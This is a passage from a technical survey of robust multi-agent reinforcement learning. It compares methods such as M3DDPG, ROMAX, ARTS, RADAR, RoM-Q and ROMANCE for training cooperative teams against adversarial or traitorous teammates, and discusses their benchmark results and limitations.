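Later papers that use M3DDPG as a baseline have kept the steps small. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tuned them between 0.00001 and 0.01, and *SAJA* (2025) used 0.001 in a version with one shared critic. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) explains that in fully cooperative tasks, a large step left the critic unable to evaluate the current situation properly, and training could not converge. The largest steps that worked were 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in a task where ten robots gather in one place.

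StarCraft's actions are discrete, so that experiment shifted action probabilities instead. If the length of the shift is 0.003, a teammate that attacks with probability 0.9 would still attack with probability of about 0.897, whereas a traitor can stop attacking altogether.

Some of the instability comes from the underlying algorithm. In one environment of *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a benchmark of games that mix cooperation and competition, both MADDPG and M3DDPG diverged on every random seed when the reward was cooperative, and mostly converged when each agent had a private reward. M3DDPG also had sporadic numerical failures in five other environments, which the paper does not explain.

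### The four particle-world experiments

Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four of the particle-world games used to test MADDPG. Each game has a cooperating group and one opponent.

| Game | Cooperating agents | What they must do | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert communication | 2 | Pass a message using a private key | Tries to decode the message |
| Keep-away | 2 | Reach a landmark and push the opponent off it | Tries to occupy the landmark |
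| Physical deception | 2 | Reach the right one of two landmarks without giving it away | Looks for the right landmark |
| Predator-prey | 3 | Catch faster prey among two obstacles | Flees |

In the first test, they trained both sides with MADDPG and with M3DDPG, then had the resulting policies play each other from 2,500 fixed starting configurations. They plotted the cooperating group's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. In all four games, the group scored highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG opponent and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG opponent. The M3DDPG policies were therefore better in both roles.

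In the second, harder test, Li, Wu and colleagues replaced the opponent with an adaptive attacker trained from scratch. M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than MADDPG agents in every game, although the attacker could do more damage in some games than in others. For example, the private key makes the coded message very hard to break, while in physical deception a clever opponent can work out the target from the two agents' first moves.

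In both tests, the attacker played the opponent role that the agents had faced throughout training. The experiments show that M3DDPG helps when a known opponent changes its strategy, but they did not test what happens when a teammate turns adversarial, for example when one of three predators starts protecting the prey. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) likewise describes the improvements as limited to adversarial tasks.

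### Bounding the worst case with ROMAX

Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, pointed out that any particular harmful action, including one found by a single gradient step, gives only an upper bound on the minimum, because a worse action may exist. In the example above, the step found −0.16 while the true minimum was −2.25. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the minimum rises too, so they looked for a lower bound.

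Their critic is built from rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input $z$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The kink at zero is what makes the minimisation hard. If $z$ is known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, ROMAX replaces the exact output $x=\max(0,z)$ with a triangle of permitted values:

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For example, with $l=-1$, $u=3$ and $z=1$, the true output is 1, and the relaxed unit may output anything from 1 to 1.5. All the constraints are now linear, so a computer can solve the minimisation efficiently. The relaxed network allows every true output and some that the real network cannot produce, so its minimum $\bar Q_i$ is never higher than the true minimum.

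The method searches a ball around the other agents' current actions, with a maximum radius of 0.1 in the experiments. Within that ball, it does not depend on the local slope. In the two-number game, searching a ball of radius 0.2 around the optimum would find a loss of at least 0.04, whereas the plain gradient step finds none.

The bound can be very loose early in training, so the actor maximises a mixture:

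$$(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i(x,a_i,a_{-i})+\kappa_i\,\bar Q_i(x,a_i,a^*_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ are the other agents' actions, $a^*_{-i}$ are the most harmful ones under the relaxation, and $\kappa_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Sun, Kim and How call the result certified robustness. The certificate applies to the relaxed term, and when $\kappa_i$ is below 1 the mixture is no longer a lower bound on the worst case. The certificate also covers only the critic's prediction, which may be wrong, and only teammate actions that stay inside the ball.

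The comparison used predator-prey and physical deception. Each method's policies played against policies from all three methods, in 250 episodes per pairing across 25 combinations of random seeds. The scores below are average rewards per step, summed over the three pairings.

| Method | Three predators | Prey | Both roles | Deceiving pair | Lone opponent | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
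| MADDPG | 0.174 | −2.361 | −2.187 | 0.835 | −2.298 | −1.463 |
| M3DDPG | 0.514 | −2.047 | −1.533 | 0.848 | −2.400 | −1.552 |
| ROMAX | 1.120 | −1.173 | −0.053 | 0.892 | −1.697 | −0.805 |

ROMAX has the best total in both games. In predator-prey, the cooperating predators and the prey both improve substantially. In physical deception, nearly all the gain comes from the lone opponent. The cooperating pair scores 0.892 with ROMAX and 0.848 with M3DDPG, a difference much smaller than M3DDPG's reported error of 0.139. M3DDPG's total in that game is slightly below MADDPG's, which Sun, Kim and How attribute to a step size that does not transfer between tasks.

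They also froze the prey and trained new predators against it, with three random seeds. The ROMAX prey kept the highest reward, and M3DDPG did about as well as MADDPG. Li, Wu and colleagues had found a clear advantage for M3DDPG in the same game, but they froze the predators and retrained the prey. As in the earlier experiments, the attackers were opponents from the start.

The extra computation may also be larger than first measured. Sun, Kim and How report that an iteration of ROMAX takes 1.08 times as long as one of MADDPG. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* reports a ratio of 1.7 in a four-marine StarCraft battle and 4.6 with ten gathering robots. For M3DDPG, the ratios were 1.5 and 3.5.

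### Training as the only loyal agent

Both methods treat all of an agent's teammates as hostile, even when at most one of them will be. In a team of four marines, each agent prepares for three hostile teammates, and their assumptions contradict each other because agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is hostile while agent 2 assumes the same of agent 1. Li, Guo and colleagues call the resulting strategies overly conservative, since an attacker is unlikely to control every agent. They classify this approach as ex ante optimisation, which does not use teammates' behaviour to infer whether they are hostile.

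Applying the exact minimum can lower the payoff when both players are loyal, as in the climbing game. The agent's worst outcomes are 0 for action 1 and −30 for actions 2 and 3, so it plays 1. The partner's worst outcomes are −30 for actions 1 and 2 and 0 for action 3, so it plays 3. They receive 5, although 11 was available.

In harder tasks, the agent may learn nothing. One variant of Level-Based Foraging needs every agent to load each item. A worst-case teammate never loads, so the learning agent earns 0 whether it walks to the food or stands in a corner. Since no action improves the worst case, the gradient is zero and the agent never learns the task.

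*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure for adversarial training in cooperative games generally, but does not test M3DDPG. In its small example, the adversary has an action that gives both players −1 whatever the other does, so it always plays that action and its partner has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, and prevent it by allowing the adversary only policies that would be the best reply to some possible partner. In the example, the adversary must then choose an action that suits a different partner from the one it has. The learner responds by playing two actions with equal probability, which guarantees it an average payoff of at least 0.5 against any such adversary.

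M3DDPG takes small steps, which mostly avoids the lack of a learning signal but prepares the team only for small deviations. Results against actual traitors are mixed. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, M3DDPG did substantially better than MADDPG when ten physical robots had to gather with an adversary among them, although the adversary still misled one or several robots. In StarCraft, Li, Guo and colleagues found that a single traitor easily swayed M3DDPG agents.

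The remedy of Lauffer and colleagues has a different gap, because it prepares an agent for partners who want to cooperate but follow another convention, and excludes deliberate saboteurs by design. This exclusion does no harm where sabotage makes every action equally bad, but in a battle that three loyal marines could still win without the fourth, it removes the cases the team most needs to practise.

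## Replacing part of the team with trained antagonists

A team can prepare for such cases by training with a learned attacker that controls one of its members and acts against the rest. The attacker's actions are executed in the environment, unlike M3DDPG's shifted actions, so the other members learn from episodes in which a teammate actually deserts or obstructs them.

### ARTS and the fixed antagonist ratio

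*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scheme of this kind called ARTS. It trains a loyal policy and an antagonist policy for each of the $N$ team members, and the antagonist's reward is the negative of the team's. The antagonist ratio, the share of members that antagonists replace, stays fixed throughout training. With four members and a ratio of 0.5, ARTS randomly picks two members at the start of each episode to follow their antagonist policies, while the other two follow their loyal ones. After the episode, ARTS updates a single critic that takes the full state and all the actions as input. It then simultaneously updates the policies used in that episode, the loyal ones to increase the critic's value and the antagonist ones to decrease it.

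In a team of eight with four antagonists, a loyal agent can face 35 possible groups of antagonists. ARTS samples these groups instead of training separate attackers for each, so it needs only $2N$ policies. Antagonists can see which members are on their side, but loyal agents cannot.

The tests used a simulated factory, a five-by-five grid of machines linked by conveyor belts. Each agent has 50 steps to visit machines for four random tasks and then reach the exit. The team earns 1 point for each completed task and each agent that exits, and loses 0.1 points per step for every unfinished agent. Agents can share a position only at certain hubs, so an antagonist can do harm just by standing in the way.

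Phan and colleagues trained teams of four and eight at antagonist ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with 50 runs of 5,000 episodes per setting. The agents learned either by QMIX or by independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The researchers then paired randomly drawn loyal teams with randomly drawn antagonists and measured the share of loyal agents that finished. When antagonists made up at least three-quarters of the team, teams trained without antagonists never had more than half of their loyal agents finish. Teams trained at a ratio of 0.75 coped well. In teams of eight independent learners, for example, more than 60 per cent of the loyal agents finished whenever antagonists made up at least half of the team.

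The results for independent learners overstate the benefit, however. When trained with eight agents and no antagonists, they never learned to finish the task, so their failure under attack doesn't show that they were fragile. QMIX is a fairer comparison because it learned the task with or without antagonists in training. When trained without them, its completion rate still stayed above one half as long as antagonists made up no more than half of the team.

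In the eight-agent factory, teams trained at 0.75 also finished less often alongside agents that had trained purely to cooperate. Antagonists approach other agents to block their paths, and since loyal agents can't tell which agents are antagonists, they learn to avoid everyone. *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, 2023) describes this as a trade-off in which policies trained at one fixed ratio may do well in a fully loyal team or among many antagonists, but rarely in both.

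QMixMax, the most extreme variant, trained one loyal agent against $N-1$ antagonists. Its loyal agents improved slightly faster at first than those trained in other ways, but got much worse after about 3,000 episodes and did poorly in every test. Its antagonists were the most effective in the four-agent factory, where 67 per cent of the time they kept loyal agents from finishing. A ratio that produces strong antagonists can therefore be a bad one for training loyal agents.

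### RADAR's changing ratio

A designer rarely knows in advance how many members will fail. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, therefore let the ratio vary. Their method, RADAR, keeps a loyal and an antagonist policy for every member and trains them in phases:

1. At the start of a phase, it draws a ratio $R$ uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, including 0 but not 1.
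2. For each of the phase's ten episodes, it picks $\lceil RN\rceil$ members at random to act on their antagonist policies. The other $\lfloor(1-R)N\rfloor$ act on their loyal ones.
3. The two sides play the episodes.
4. In odd-numbered phases, it updates the loyal policies that took part and freezes the antagonists. In even-numbered phases, it does the reverse.
5. It repeats this for 4,000 phases.

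The second step always rounds the number of antagonists up and the number of loyal agents down. With four members and a ratio of 0.3, 1.2 antagonists are rounded up to two and 2.8 loyal agents are rounded down to two.

| Ratio drawn | Loyal agents | Antagonists | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |
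| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Above 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 |

If the program follows the published rule, the full loyal team practically never trains together. A quarter of the phases contain no loyal agents, so about 500 of the 2,000 phases meant for updating loyal policies have nothing to update. With 16 members, only one phase in 16 has no loyal agents, but the full loyal team still practically never trains together. Reserving some phases for a ratio of exactly 0 would be a simple remedy.

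The changing team size also affects the choice of critic. QMIX's mixing network expects a fixed number of inputs, whereas the sum used by VDN can have any number of terms. RADAR therefore learns one sum for each side:

$$\sum_{i\in\text{loyal}}Q_i(h_i,a_i)\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{N}\,G\right],\qquad \sum_{j\in\text{antagonists}}Q_j(h_j,a_j)\approx-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{N}\,G\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of loyal agents in the episode and $G$ is the discounted reward they go on to collect. The two sides need separate sums because their rewards cancel out, so a single sum over all agents could fit the data by predicting zero everywhere.

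Phan and colleagues say the factor $n/N$ normalises returns so that episodes with few antagonists, which have larger returns, don't dominate. As printed, it appears to do the opposite. Ignoring discounting and time penalties, a loyal agent that completes the factory task earns the team 5 points, so three such agents earn 15 and one earns 5. Multiplying by $n/N$ turns these into 11.25 and 1.25, which raises their ratio from 3:1 to 9:1, whereas dividing by $n$ would make both 5.

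### How RADAR performed

The experiments reused the factory domain with 4 and 16 agents and a time penalty of only 0.01. The second domain was a predator-prey game with four predators on a seven-by-seven grid or eight on a ten-by-ten grid. There were half as many prey as predators, and the prey moved randomly. A predator catches prey by reaching its square while another predator is within sight, so an antagonist can do harm by staying away. The score was the average number of prey a loyal agent caught or task lists it completed.

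Each method had 20 training runs of 40,000 episodes. Its agents were then tested with unfamiliar loyal partners and with antagonists trained in advance, and the lowest score counted as worst-case performance. RADAR did best on this measure in three of the four settings. In the smallest predator-prey game, three methods trained without antagonists did about as well. When half of the team were unfamiliar loyal agents, RADAR scored slightly lower than these methods in three settings and higher in the 16-agent factory.

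M3DDPG came last in every setting on both measures. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the weak training signal that comes from treating every teammate as hostile. But some of the poor performance may come from MADDPG, the algorithm M3DDPG extends, which was designed for continuous actions, whereas both games have discrete ones. The comparison did not include plain MADDPG, which would have helped test this.

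The experiments compared RADAR with fixed-ratio versions of itself rather than with ARTS. These versions keep RADAR's alternating updates and summed values, so the comparison tests only the value of varying the ratio of antagonists. No fixed ratio was best everywhere. Training without antagonists beat a ratio of one half on average in the four-agent factory, but one half was clearly better in the 16-agent factory. RADAR came first or second in each case without any tuning. With a single loyal agent, performance rose fastest and then declined, as in QMixMax, because the antagonists learned to stall that agent.

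Summing the values also helped. In the four-agent factory, independent learners given the same random-ratio training did worse than every version of RADAR except the one with a single loyal agent.

RADAR's worst-case scores were higher in the larger teams, which have more members to compensate for a failure. The methods trained without antagonists did especially badly in the 16-agent factory. RADAR's improvement there may be partly due to the layout, because antagonists in the four-agent factory can block the entry path, which limits what even an optimal team could achieve.

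RADAR chooses its traitors at random and gives them control for a whole episode, even when sabotage makes little difference. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a "switcher" that decides when a malfunction occurs and which agent it affects, to concentrate faults in states critical to performance. A separate adversary controls the faulty behaviour, which can be random or worst-case.

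### Calculating which member it would be worst to lose

Random replacement also ignores how much the team depends on each member. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, compute the most harmful choice of members directly. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, has a central learner with a table of values for every state and joint action. It never simulates an attack during training. Instead, when it updates the table, it values the next state as

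$$V(s)=\min_{C}\ \max_{\pi_{-C}}\ \min_{a_C}\ \sum_{a_{-C}}\pi_{-C}(a_{-C}\mid s)\,Q(s,a_C,a_{-C})$$

where $C$ ranges over all groups of $K$ members that an attacker might control. For each group, a linear program finds the best random strategy $\pi_{-C}$ for the remaining members, given that the attacked ones respond as harmfully as possible. RoM-Q then keeps the group with the lowest value. The number of programs is $N$ choose $K$, so a team of 16 with four attackers would need 1,820 of them per update.

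The test used a network of two computers, each able to hold three tasks. Processing a task or passing it on carries a small penalty, and overflowing carries a penalty of 100 points. Ordinary Q-learning reduced processing penalties by keeping both computers close to full. This worked without attackers, but its reward dropped sharply when attackers controlled a computer in more than about one step in ten. RoM-Q processed tasks often and kept both computers well below capacity. Its reward was slightly lower than Q-learning's without attacks, but higher than that of both Q-learning and a standard minimax method against all three attack policies tested.

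In the formula, the minimum over groups is outside the maximum over strategies, so the remaining members choose a separate best response to each possible group, as if they knew which members the attacker controlled. If the attackers were hidden, the team would need one strategy for all the groups, and its guaranteed reward might be lower. The two-computer test cannot show this difference, because a loyal computer under this kind of attack has only one possible suspect.

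### What becomes computable against a known adversary

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that the team knows who the adversary is. In an adversarial team Markov game, $n$ players share a reward and a single adversary gains whatever the team loses. All players see the full state. The aim is to find an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

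Their algorithm, IPGMax, resembles the alternating training of RARL:

1. With the team's policies fixed, the adversary finds its best reply.
2. Each team member takes one small gradient step to reduce the adversary's reward, without communicating with the others.
3. After many rounds, the algorithm selects the team's policies from one of them and solves a linear program for the adversary's policy.

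The linear program is needed because a best reply may not form an equilibrium. In a penalty shoot-out, for example, if the shooter aims left and right equally often, always diving left is a best reply for the goalkeeper. But the shooter would then gain by always aiming right. The program finds a mixture of dives that removes this incentive.

Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of individual actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\epsilon$. Ten team members with six actions each have 60 individual actions in total, whereas a planner treating the team as one player would have to consider about 60 million joint actions. The guarantee is still far from practical because the algorithm's specified number of rounds includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{12}$, which is about $4\times10^{15}$ when $\gamma$ is 0.95.

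An equilibrium can also be a poor result for the team. In the climbing game, a special case where the adversary has no role, both players choosing action 2 is an equilibrium worth 7. Neither can gain by switching alone, although they could earn 11 by switching together. The best policy for an uncoordinated team is the team-maxmin policy, which earns the most against the adversary's most harmful response. This policy optimizes the minimax objective, and computing it is intractable even in three-player team games. If the adversary's identity is known, some equilibrium can be computed efficiently, but it may not be the best one for the team.

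Computing an equilibrium to high precision is also probably infeasible. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) proves that the problem without states is complete for CLS, a class of search problems that researchers believe has no efficient general algorithm. An algorithm whose running time grew only with the number of digits of precision would solve every problem in that class efficiently. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that the problem is this hard even with two team members and one adversary.

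IPGMax requires the rewards and transition probabilities as input. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes this requirement. In its algorithm, players take turns to update and learn from sampled episodes, where each player sees only the state and its own reward. The number of samples is again polynomial.

Neither algorithm handles a traitor whose identity is hidden, because their policies depend only on the current state and have no memory. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* considers an attacker that can corrupt any group of up to $k$ of the $n$ agents at deployment. It proves that a suitable equilibrium exists and gives a method that converges to it under standard assumptions. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) also treats the adversary's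 objective as unknown.

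## Training against a population of attackers

ARTS and RADAR train one antagonist policy for each team member, so the loyal agents can learn to counter that policy's behavior but remain vulnerable to other attackers. For example, the antagonist in the four-marine battle might find that it can lure allies away by walking off. The team would then learn to ignore a marine that walks off, but would get no practice with one that stays in line and holds its fire. The antagonist may never discover this second tactic, because its training mostly refines what already works.

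*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of how narrow the gains from training against an attacker can be. Its attacker controls neutral units in a StarCraft battle, not members of the team. Before retraining, the team won 95 per cent of its battles without the attacker and none with it. After retraining against the attacker, the team won 80 per cent of battles with the attacker present but only 35 per cent without it.

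### RAP: several disturbers for one robot

Vinitsky and colleagues designed RAP (robustness via adversary populations) to prevent the overfitting they had found when training single robots. It maximises the robot's average reward over $n$ disturbers, each of which tries to minimise it:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\,a_t+\alpha\bar a^i_t)\right]$$

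Here $\theta$ and $\phi_i$ are the parameters of the robot and of disturber $i$, and $\alpha$ scales the disturber's action $\bar a^i_t$ before it is added to the robot's command $a_t$. One disturber is chosen uniformly at random for each episode. After a batch of episodes, PPO updates the robot on all of them. It updates each disturber only on the episodes that disturber played, using the negative of the robot's reward.

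The earlier example of a robot walking in the wind shows why this can help. Let $x$ be how far the robot leans north, let $w$ be 1 for a north wind and −1 for a south wind, and suppose the robot loses $(x-w)^2$. If the only disturber always sends a north wind, the best lean is 1, but the robot then loses 4 when the wind comes from the south. With two north winds and one south wind in the population, the lean with the lowest average loss is 1/3, and its worst-case loss is about 1.8. An even split would reduce that to 1, the lowest worst-case loss any lean can achieve.

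However, all the disturbers have the same reward, so they could change direction together and restart the cycle. RAP doesn't reward them for being different, and relies on random starting parameters and noisy gradients to make them differ. Vinitsky and colleagues found this sufficient for their tasks.

The table gives average rewards over ten training runs and extends the earlier comparison of zero and one disturbers to larger populations. The last column gives the rewards of robots trained without a disturber, on masses and frictions drawn at random from the ranges used in the mass and friction test.

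| Robot and test | No disturber | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, body parts | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, body parts | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
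| Ant, body parts | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Three disturbers beat one in every row, but the gain is large only on Hopper. Randomizing the physics beat three disturbers on Hopper and Ant. It did badly on HalfCheetah because the robot learned to handle low friction at the expense of all other conditions.

Adding more disturbers does not always help. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained Hopper with up to eleven, reward on the body-part tests rose as the number of disturbers increased to three, then generally declined. They kept total experience constant, so each of eleven disturbers trained on about 9 per cent of it. They suspect that with many disturbers the robot learns to exploit poorly trained opponents, but they did not establish this.

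Averaging can also hide a weakness. In the tests that swapped disturbers between training runs, the scores for populations were averages over three disturbers, so two weak disturbers could mask a dangerous one.

### ROMANCE and the limited attack budget

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, applied the idea to cooperative teams. Their method, ROMANCE, trains a QMIX team against attackers that can override a member's action. An attacker sees the full state and the number of attacks it has left, and may change at most $K$ actions per episode:

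$$\sum_t\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat a^i_t\neq a^i_t\right]\le K$$

Here $a^i_t$ is the action that member $i$ planned and $\hat a^i_t$ is the action it carried out. Yuan and colleagues set this limit because unlimited attacks could destroy the team.

At each step, a learned policy $v$ either picks one team member to attack or waits. A fixed rule makes the chosen member take the action with its lowest Q-value, so the attacker learns only whom to attack and when. While the team's policies are frozen, training the attacker is an ordinary single-agent problem whose state includes the number of attacks left, $k$. Yuan and colleagues prove that solving this problem gives the most harmful attacker that uses the fixed rule.

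On the map 3m, three marines fight three others, and the attacker has four attacks. An invented 30-step episode might go as follows.

| Steps | Situation | Attacker's choice | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | The marines advance | Waits | 4 |
| 12–13 | Both sides open fire | Overrides marine 1 twice | 2 |
| 14–18 | The marines regroup | Waits | 2 |
| 19 | Marine 2, badly hurt, tries to retreat | Overrides marine 2 | 1 |
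| 20 | Marine 3 is about to kill an enemy | Overrides marine 3 | 0 |
| 21–30 | The team acts normally | Cannot attack | 0 |

The attacker has changed 4 of the team's 90 actions, whereas a traitor controlling one marine throughout would have chosen 30. The budget therefore represents brief faults or intrusions that can move between team members. Identifying the affected member does little to help the others, because the attack may move to any of them next.

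### Learning to save attacks

An untrained attacker that chose between the three marines and waiting with equal probability would attack on three steps out of four. It would run out after five or six steps, before the fight began, and would rarely discover that later attacks do more damage. ROMANCE therefore penalises attackers for departing from a reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$ that seldom attacks. The best policy under this penalty is

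$$v(i\mid s,k)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar Q(s,k,i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the attacker's own estimate of future reward, including later penalties, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.04 and the reference probability of attacking to 0.05 per step, divided equally among the members.

By itself, the reference policy would attack an average of 1.5 times in 30 steps and use all four attacks in about 6 per cent of episodes. The exponential term can make an attack likely despite its low reference probability if its estimated value is high enough. On 3m, attacking a particular marine becomes as likely as waiting when its estimated value is 0.16 higher than that of waiting, and about 30 times as likely as waiting when it is 0.3 higher.

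### Keeping the attackers harmful and different

Unlike RAP, ROMANCE rewards its attackers for differing from each other. It measures their differences by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(v_j\,\Vert\,\bar v\right)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $n$ attackers' policies and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is zero when all the attackers make the same choices. ROMANCE averages it over states in which at least one of them attacks. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much this diversity counts relative to the harm done.

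A population can still drift away from its early tactics, and the team may then forget how to handle them. ROMANCE therefore also keeps an archive of attackers, which it updates in each of 800 generations:

1. It selects four attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most harm.
2. With the team frozen, the four play against it and update their policies to become more harmful and more different.
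3. With the attackers frozen, the team trains against all four.
4. It compares each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ enough, the new one joins the archive. Otherwise, one of the two stays, chosen at random.
5. If the archive grows beyond its capacity of 15, the oldest attacker leaves.

These rules don't guarantee that attackers stay in the archive for long. If all four new attackers were different enough to join in every generation, the whole archive would be replaced in about four generations. The random choice between similar attackers can also discard the more harmful one.

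Yuan and colleagues present a theorem that training raises a lower bound on the team's reward when attackers act at random. The proof assumes that $\mathbb{E}[fg]\ge\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g]$, which is not generally true. For a fair coin, if $f$ is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and $g$ is the reverse, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4. The method does not depend on this theorem, because a frozen attacker that acts at random only makes the team's environment more random.

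### How ROMANCE performed

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with plain QMIX, training with random attacks, and team versions of RARL (one attacker) and RAP (a population). The RARL and RAP attackers had the same penalty for frequent attacks as ROMANCE's, so the comparison with RAP mainly tests the diversity term and the archive. The table shows percentage win rates against attackers learned in separate runs of ROMANCE's own generator.

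| Map | $K$ | QMIX | Random attacks | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 4 | 20.7 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
| 8m | 5 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM | 8 | 37.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 6 | 35.2 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

ROMANCE has the highest win rate on every map, and its advantage over RAP is statistically significant on four of the six. On MMM and 1c3s5z, which mix three types of unit, training against one learned attacker worked worse than training against random attacks. Yuan and colleagues believe that teams with many different units easily overfit to one type of attacker.

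The test attackers came from the same generator as the attackers ROMANCE's teams had trained against, which favours ROMANCE. Results under random attacks suggest that this matters. In those tests, ROMANCE won 78.1 per cent of games on 3m and 76.2 per cent on 8m, both at least ten points lower than against the supposedly stronger learned attackers. Plain QMIX won 78.7 per cent on 3m, slightly more than ROMANCE. ROMANCE's teams may have specialised in resisting learned attacks, although the random attacks may also have been more frequent.

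A team trained for one budget may face another. After training with $K=8$ on 2s3z, the win rates changed as follows.

| Attacks allowed in the test | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| RARL | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| ROMANCE | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 41.5 |

By 12 attacks, RAP no longer outperforms training against a single attacker, while ROMANCE keeps a clear lead. But ROMANCE still loses more than half of its battles at 12 attacks, and a traitor that controlled one team member throughout a 30-step episode would override far more than 12 actions.

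Yuan and colleagues also varied the settings on 2s3z. The win rate against learned attackers was 66 to 69 per cent with two or three attackers per generation, and 79 to 82 per cent with four to six. It was 71 per cent with an archive of 11, 82 per cent with 15 and 84 per cent with 17. In the 8-attack test, training with 9 attacks gave 84.4 per cent and training with 8 gave 81.6 per cent, although they write that a team does best when its training budget matches the test budget. The difference is about the size of the error margins.

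On 3s_vs_3z, setting the diversity weight $\alpha$ to 0 or 0.01 lowered the win rate, while values from 0.1 to 10 made little difference, so some reward for diversity seems necessary. Later papers still compare their methods with RAP and ROMANCE, including *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies coordinated attacks on several teammates.

### Whether diversity covers the harmful behaviours

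ROMANCE measures diversity only by which agents the attackers strike and when. Suppose one attacker always overrides marine 1 at step 12 and another does so at step 13. Their choices at step 12 differ completely, so the divergence reaches its maximum for two attackers, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), even though the two attacks may do almost the same damage.

All the attackers use the lowest-Q rule, which Lee and colleagues found often makes QMIX units just move back and forth. When Yuan and colleagues plotted the attackers' behaviour in two dimensions, ROMANCE's attackers were much more spread out than those of an ordinary population. But they all share the same rule, so the spread does not show that they include, for example, a traitor that lures its allies away over many steps.

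Another option is to compare what the attacks do to the team. AlphaGalileo, a research news service, describes such a method for attacks on the messages between agents. The method trains a network to summarise the attacked team's trajectories and uses the summaries to tell attackers apart. Two attackers that cause the same collapse at slightly different moments could then count as similar.

A diversity score based on results can also mislead, as Lauffer and colleagues found in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare meals together. One existing method looks for different strategies by training agents to score highly with their own partner and poorly with others. In one kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with others because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to block unfamiliar partners. The gap made their strategies look incompatible. When Lauffer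 and colleagues required every policy to be a best reply to some partner, agents scored 240 both with their own partner and with others, so this kitchen had little real diversity.

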